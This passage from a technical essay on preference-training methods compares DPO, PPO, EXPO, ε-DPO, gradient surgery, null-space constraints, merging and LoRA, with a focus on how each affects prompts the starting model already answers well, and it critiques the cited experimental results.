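The results on the other two datasets, UltraFeedback and summarisation, are less clear. PPO also improved fewer answers there, so it may just have changed the model less.

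In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of the pairs matters when the loss stays the same. They trained two Baichuan2 models with DPO on mathematics problems. In one version, the model being trained wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. The other versions replaced the preferred answer with the dataset's solution, the rejected answer with one from Qwen1.5-7B, or both. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two mathematics tests.

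| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The models improved most when they had written both answers in each pair. Training the smaller model on pairs of outside answers lowered its score by more than 5 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that outside data makes DPO worse, but the larger model's results support this only weakly. That model improved by 2 points when both answers came from outside, more than with either mix of its own and outside answers.

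The models' own answers appear to come from the starting model, with no new samples drawn during training, so this was not full online training either. The source of the answers also affects their quality and style. For instance, a weak model's mistakes may be easy to spot, so a pair containing such a mistake may provide little training signal.

Yan and colleagues explain the result by how quickly the rejected answers lose probability. In their experiments, that probability fell most slowly when the model had generated both answers, which fits the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe.

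Their mathematical argument that reward models are better is weaker, because it measures the two methods in different units. They show that the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability can become far larger than the gradient for the preferred answer's, while a reward model's gradients with respect to the two scores are always equal and opposite. But log-probabilities serve as the scores in DPO, and the DPO gradients with respect to those are also equal and opposite. Any imbalance must therefore come from how the network turns its weights into probabilities, not from the form of the loss.

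Yan and colleagues also compared PPO with DPO on writing poems and slogans that follow strict rules. PPO scored higher on six of seven criteria. Both methods scored higher than the starting model on all seven, so the comparison shows that PPO improved the model more, not that it did less damage.

Other evidence for milder side effects comes from comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues cite several, including 2025 work by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, as suggesting that reinforcement learning changes a model less. These comparisons don't establish an advantage over DPO, an offline preference method, because DPO also interfered less than supervised fine-tuning in Sasaki and Sato's small models.

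The results of the online and offline training comparisons described here are not broken down by how well the starting model answered each prompt. They make it plausible that online training does less damage overall, but they can't show that it does less damage to performance on good prompts.

Hu and colleagues dispute the broader claim that online training is better. They point out that most comparisons use DPO or closely related losses as the offline method, so the results may reflect flaws in those losses rather than in offline training itself. A common criticism of DPO, for example, is that it can't learn from prompts without preference pairs. Online RLHF can, because the reward model scores whatever the model writes. This could protect performance on good prompts that lack preference pairs, if the reward model judges the answers correctly. Hu and colleagues reply that one version of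 their offline method can also use such prompts.

This objection to the existing comparisons is fair, but it doesn't show that a better offline loss would close the gap. Hu and colleagues compare their method with DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO, but not with an online method. They also argue that offline training is simpler and that many critics of offline DPO still recommend running DPO online. However, online DPO would keep the drift they object to, because new samples don't change the margin that minimizes the loss on a good prompt.

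## Which changes to training protect the good prompts?

Each remedy works on only one of the two causes. A different loss can stop the drift on a good prompt, but training on other prompts can still change its answers. Methods that block those side effects don't stop the drift. With DPO and λ = 1, a good prompt in the data still goes from 80% to 94%. Developers can also change the data, for example by pruning hard prompts, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to safety data, or sampling online.

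### Two losses that leave a good prompt alone

Hu and colleagues propose a method called EXPO, short for explicit preference optimisation. It grew out of a loss named TYPO, which Hu and colleagues designed in 2024 with the same aims. EXPO comes in two versions, and both start from the preference that a policy implies between two responses:

p_π(a over b) = π(a|x) / [π(a|x) + π(b|x)].

Write p_ref for the same quantity under the reference policy. The regression version minimises, on average over the pairs,

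(p_π(preferred over rejected) − [λ · p_ref(preferred over rejected) + 1 − λ])²,

with λ between 0 and 1. A squared loss is smallest at the average of its targets. When response a wins a comparison, the target for a's share is λ · p_ref + 1 − λ, and when a loses, the target is λ · p_ref. If a share p of people prefer a, the average target is therefore

λ · p_ref + (1 − λ) · p.

On a good prompt, p_ref equals p, so this average is p for every λ. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, the good prompt stays at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.80, while the bad prompt moves from 0.50 to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. DPO could also raise the bad prompt to 0.74, but the same setting would raise the good prompt to 0.92.

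EXPO also corrects two kinds of error that DPO can't.

| Reference policy gives a | People who prefer a | EXPO, λ = 0.2 | DPO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 95% | 80% | 83% | 99% |
| 75% | 50% | 55% | 75% |

The compositional version adds two terms. The first is the average over pairs of

log(1 + π(rejected|x)/π(preferred|x)),

which is smallest when the policy's implied preferences match people's. The second is λ times the average of −log π(y|x) over responses y drawn from the reference policy, and it is smallest when the policy equals the reference. On a good prompt the same policy minimises both terms, so it minimises their sum for any λ. On a bad prompt with two responses, the minimum lies at (p + λ · p_ref)/(1 + λ), which is again 0.74 if λ = 0.25.

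In this idealised setting, the pull towards the reference policy does not help. With λ = 0, both prompts would end at exactly 80%, so the pull at λ = 0.2 lowers the bad prompt by six points without improving the good one. It is still worth keeping because real labels are few and noisy. EXPO also has a drawback for anyone who wants the highest reward, because it aims for preference matching even on questions with one correct answer.

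Hu and colleagues tested the compositional version of EXPO in their two-prompt experiment, where the policy is a table of six numbers and DPO, IPO and f-DPO all drifted on the good prompt. They report that EXPO kept the ideal probabilities on the good prompt and improved the policy on the bad one over a broad range of λ, which confirms the mathematics for a policy this small.

### How far does the guarantee reach?

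The proof assumes that the policy can fit each prompt separately and that the data show how preferences divide. With a single label per prompt, the second assumption fails. On the good prompt with λ = 0.2, the regression target becomes 0.96 if the annotator chose a and 0.16 if the annotator chose b. Four in five annotators choose a, so the targets average 0.80 over many labels, but no single prompt has that target. The compositional version does no better, since at λ = 0.05, which Hu and colleagues used on Anthropic's data, one label would move the good prompt to 99% or 4%.

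A real model can avoid this by averaging labels across similar prompts, as a reward model can. But this averaging works only through shared parameters, which also allow interference. So the two assumptions conflict on ordinary data with one label per prompt. A model flexible enough to treat every prompt separately would learn the single annotator's vote on each prompt instead of how annotators as a group would split.

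The Berlin Wall example shows how shared parameters can undo the guarantee even with perfect data. These results are from the regression version with λ = 0.2.

| Situation | Bad prompt: brief answer (ideal 80%) | Good prompt: long answer (ideal 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts in the data, two adjustable weights | 74% | 80% |
| Good prompt missing from the data | 74% | 68% |
| Both prompts in the data, one adjustable number | 69% | 71% |

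In the last row, EXPO does more damage to the good prompt than DPO, which left it at 76% (and the bad prompt at 59%). DPO's loss pushes the good prompt towards more long answers from the first step, which happens to offset part of the interference. EXPO doesn't push the good prompt that way until the damage has begun.

Like DPO, the regression version leaves responses outside the compared pair unconstrained. The second term of the compositional version closes this gap by penalising the policy for dropping any response the reference policy often gives. Developers can compute this term on prompts without labels, so they could also apply it to good prompts that are missing from the preference data, which would protect those prompts from interference too.

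Long responses cause a practical difficulty. If the reference policy's log-probabilities for two long answers differ by 12, its implied preference between them is above 99.999%, even if people are split 80 to 20. At that level, p_π hardly changes when the log-probabilities do, so the gradient of the regression loss is tens of thousands of times smaller than it would be near 80%. Under the formula as written, few real prompts with long answers would count as good, and training would barely correct the bad ones. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response would help, but Hu and colleagues leave that to future work.

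### What does the AlpacaEval result test?

The regression version did well on real data. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B base model, after supervised fine-tuning, on UltraFeedback with each loss. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
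| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| EXPO, regression version | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO's 3.6-point lead appears only after the correction for length. The researchers took the penalty strengths and learning rates for DPO and IPO from another paper but had to use a different batch size, so retuning DPO and IPO might narrow the gap.

Neither column shows whether a method preserves performance on the good prompts. A method that did 8 points better than DPO on three-quarters of the prompts and 9.5 points worse on the rest would still lead by about 3.6 points on average. The starting model also won only 6.3% of its comparisons, so it had few winning answers to lose.

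On Anthropic's data, Hu and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 did not substantially change the regression version's results. In the two-response example, the same change would cut the bad prompt's gain from 24 points to 15. This difference suggests that the formula is a loose guide to real training.

### A different penalty strength for each pair

Developers could instead keep the DPO loss and vary λ. If a prompt has two responses and 80% of people prefer a, the value of λ that brings DPO exactly to 80% depends on the starting point.

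| Reference policy gives a | λ needed to end at 80% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.6 |
| 80% | infinite |
| 95% | no positive value works |

To choose these values, developers would need to know how people's preferences are divided and how well the reference policy already matches them. The methods that adjust λ during training use neither piece of information.

*β-DPO* (2024) adjusts λ for each batch. It uses a higher λ where the implicit reward margin (λ times the margin) is large, on the theory that the model learns nothing useful from pairs whose responses differ too much in quality. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that β-DPO sets one λ for a whole batch, although λ is supposed to depend on the quality of each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, sets λ for each pair. At each step it estimates how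 strongly the model would favour the preferred response if λ were slightly lower or slightly higher. If either change would separate the two responses more clearly, ε-DPO makes that change.

The estimate is cheap because it needs no extra training. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and mixing the logits of the current model and the reference policy approximates a model trained with a different λ:

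(1 + ε) · current logits − ε · reference logits ≈ logits at λ/(1 + ε).

For single-token responses, moving further from the reference policy raises the log-odds of the preferred response by ε times the margin, so ε-DPO lowers λ when the margin is positive and raises it when the margin is negative. This rule is less exact for longer responses. In both cases, the change in λ depends on which way training has moved the model since the start, not on whether the reference policy was good. If the model has begun to drift towards the majority's answer on a good prompt, ε-DPO would relax the penalty.

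ε-DPO had higher overall scores than DPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 32.6% and ε-DPO scored 36.7%. With a Mistral 7B model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.8% with DPO to 35.6% with ε-DPO, but the gain on Arena-Hard was less than a point, and several other methods did better there. The figures for β-DPO and most of the other methods come from earlier papers, not from new runs under the same conditions.

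Lee and colleagues report that β-DPO tends to raise λ on pairs with large margins, while ε-DPO tends to raise it on pairs with small ones. Both beat DPO on average despite this difference, so a better average is little evidence that either method identifies the prompts that need protection.

A higher λ can speed up a good prompt's drift from the reference policy. In the DPO loss, λ limits the margin but also multiplies the gradient, so doubling it for one pair halves the margin at which that pair would settle and doubles its first step. Most runs stop long before the limit, so a good prompt with twice the usual λ could end up further from the reference policy than the other prompts. Lee and colleagues use this effect, raising λ on confusing pairs so that the model learns more from them. Developers who want to protect good prompts could instead divide each pair's loss by its λ, which removes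 the larger first step.

The logit formula could also be used to vary the penalty after training. Lee and colleagues take the formula from 2024 work by Liu and others on adjusting a trained model while it generates text. A developer could choose a different mix of the two models' logits for each prompt, and a mix with no weight on the trained model reproduces the reference policy's answer exactly. Using that mix for good prompts would undo both drift and interference, with no loss on the bad prompts. But the developer would have to run two models and recognise good prompts as they arrive.

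### Four remedies for interference, compared

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compare mixing in general data, editing gradients, low-rank training and merging. They trained two chat models with DPO on 10,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives scores on StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists harmful requests, and on IFEval, which tests how well it follows exact instructions. The harmful requests serve as the bad prompts here. The IFEval prompts are a rough stand-in for good ones, since the models already handled about two-thirds of them correctly.

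| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: StrongReject | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B: StrongReject | Qwen2.5 7B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| DPO with general data | 57.3 | 64.5 | 46.9 | 62.9 |
| DPO with edited gradients | 85.9 | 63.8 | 72.6 | 63.4 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 61.6 |
| DPO, then merging | 73.2 | 63.4 | 50.1 | 62.5 |

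Plain DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score by 26 points, so Llama's results can be used to test whether the remedies prevent that loss. Qwen lost only a point. The differences between its IFEval scores are too small to rank the methods, and the table has no repeated runs.

### Mixing in other data

When good prompts are missing from the data, the obvious remedy is to put them back. The usual precedent is PPO-ptx, a variant of OpenAI's InstructGPT training that added a pretraining-style objective to the reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues class this as replay, a standard remedy for forgetting in which a model keeps training on what it learned before.

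The effect of adding the good prompt back into training depends on how it is added. In the Berlin Wall example with two adjustable weights, adding it as a DPO preference pair stops the interference but causes the drift, so the long answer ends at 94%. Training the model to imitate the reference policy's answers to that prompt instead keeps the long answer at 80%. The bad prompt reaches 80% either way. With only one adjustable weight, imitation can't protect the good prompt, and training settles at 73% on the bad prompt and 69% on the good one.

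Sun and colleagues replayed 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, the same number as the safety examples. For Llama, this prevented nearly 90% of the IFEval loss but cut the safety gain from 41 points to less than one. Qwen kept about a ninth of its safety gain.

Mixing probably doesn't have to do this much harm. The general examples were about five times as long as the safety ones, according to the researchers' token counts for supervised fine-tuning. The general pairs may therefore have outweighed the safety pairs in training, much as images may have outweighed text answers in Janus-Pro. Sun and colleagues tested only one proportion. A smaller share of general examples, or examples chosen to resemble the prompts at risk, might do far less harm.

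Replay can also come at the end of training, after performance has dropped, instead of throughout. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, a short return to mathematics of this kind restored most of the lost score.

### Removing part of the gradient

Developers can also leave the data alone and change each step. *Gradient surgery*, which Ding and colleagues trace to 2020 work by Yu and others, compares the gradients of two tasks. If they conflict, it subtracts from one gradient the part that points against the other. For an update g and a protected gradient h, the result is

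g − (⟨g, h⟩/‖h‖²) · h,

which is perpendicular to h, so to first order it has no effect on the protected task.

In the Berlin Wall example, the update for the bad prompt points along [0.6, 0.8], and the good prompt depends only on the first coordinate. Surgery removes that coordinate from the update, leaving [0, 0.8]. A step that would have raised the log-odds of the brief answer on the bad prompt by 1 now raises them by 0.64, so its probability goes from 50% to 65% instead of 73%. The good prompt stays at 80%. Surgery slows progress on the bad prompt, but further steps can still bring it to 80%.

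In general, surgery removes a share of a step's improvement on the bad prompt equal to the squared cosine between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.6 that is 36%, and at 0.95 it is 90%. The most improvement is therefore lost when protecting the good prompts that look most like the bad ones, which are also the most exposed to interference. If the model has only one parameter, surgery removes the entire update and the bad prompt never improves.

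Sun and colleagues applied the idea to DPO. They computed one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 truthful ones, recomputed both every five steps, and removed the components along those two directions from each safety gradient. Llama kept about 71% of its safety gain and avoided 87% of its IFEval loss, a much better tradeoff than with replay. Unlike the original gradient surgery, this projection removes the shared component even when it would have helped the protected task.

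The paper's headline figures exaggerate the benefit. For Llama with DPO, Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 4.5% without the projection and 24.9% with it. Both figures average the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a rise from 1.9% to 3.05% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, enters the second average as a gain of 60%. Scores that low are also weak evidence about whether the projection preserves good answers.

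The Qwen result is also odd because the safety score rose more with the projection (72.6) than without it (63.6). To first order, removing part of a gradient can't make the safety loss fall faster, so some of the benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps from how the optimiser rescales the edited gradients or from variation between runs.

The choice of reference examples affected the results. Qwen's SimpleQA score ended at 1.9% when the researchers protected only the direction from helpful answers, and at 3.2% when they protected only the direction from truthful answers. Developers therefore have to know in advance which abilities to protect. The method is also weakest on a prompt that the model already answers as well as it can, because the harm there comes mainly from curvature, which a first-order method ignores.

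Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter constraint that avoids this weakness. They run general prompts through the original model and record the inputs K that reach each weight matrix W. They then allow only updates Δ for which ΔK = 0, so that

(W + Δ)K = WK.

The layer's output on the recorded inputs stays the same however large the update is. In practice, the constraint is approximate. The recorded inputs use almost every direction at least a little, so the method has to treat the least-used directions as if they were unused.

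Niu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from common sense, mathematics and code, and trained on safety data alone with GRPO, an online method. In Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while the MATH score went from 74.8% to 75.1%. In Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but the MATH score dropped by half a point and the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

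The most useful comparison uses GRPO throughout. Without a KL penalty, training made the models much safer but lowered their general scores. With the ordinary penalty, the models kept their general ability but lost much of the safety gain, as we would expect if the penalty limits changes on good and bad prompts alike. The projection without a penalty did well on both safety and general ability. However, increasing the protected data from 500 to 2,000 prompts improved the general scores but made the models less safe.

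Niu and colleagues don't report testing for over-refusal, and their protected prompts don't include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding these look-alikes would probably reduce safety more than adding mathematics problems does, because look-alikes and harmful requests have similar representations, so the constraint would block many of the directions that safety training uses.

Other researchers have adapted surgery to related settings. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies it to DPO with several objectives, and limits the correction so that it can't favour an objective the developer gave little weight. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) proposes a modular form for reinforcement learning, after finding that training on mathematics sharply reduced a model's earlier gains in chat. Working module by module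 makes sense if conflicts in some modules cancel against agreement in others, as Ding and colleagues found, because there would then be no conflict in the whole gradient for surgery to remove.

### Merging and restricting the weight changes

Merging averages the trained weights with the original ones:

merged weights = (1 − α) · original + α · trained.

By the first-order rule, keeping only a fraction α of the weight change scales the change on every prompt by α, so it should reduce the improvement on bad prompts and the harm on good ones by the same proportion. It can do better where the harm comes from curvature, because the curvature part of the harm shrinks with the square of α. Keeping 40% of the weight change would then keep about 40% of the gain and only 16% of that harm.

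Sun and colleagues' Llama result comes close to this. Merging kept 40% of the safety gain but only 15% of the IFEval loss. The match is partly luck, because benchmark scores don't follow log-probabilities this closely, but it fits the idea that much of the harm to good prompts is second-order. Stopping training earlier should have a similar effect, but merging is more convenient because developers can try several values of α on a finished model.

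LoRA restricts the weight update during training. With DPO alone, it kept 75% of Llama's safety gain and avoided about two-thirds of the IFEval loss. But a low rank limits only how many directions the weights can move in, not how far they move, and it leaves the model fewer ways to satisfy conflicting prompts. When Sun and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, Llama scored 43.3% on IFEval after full training and 16.8% with LoRA.
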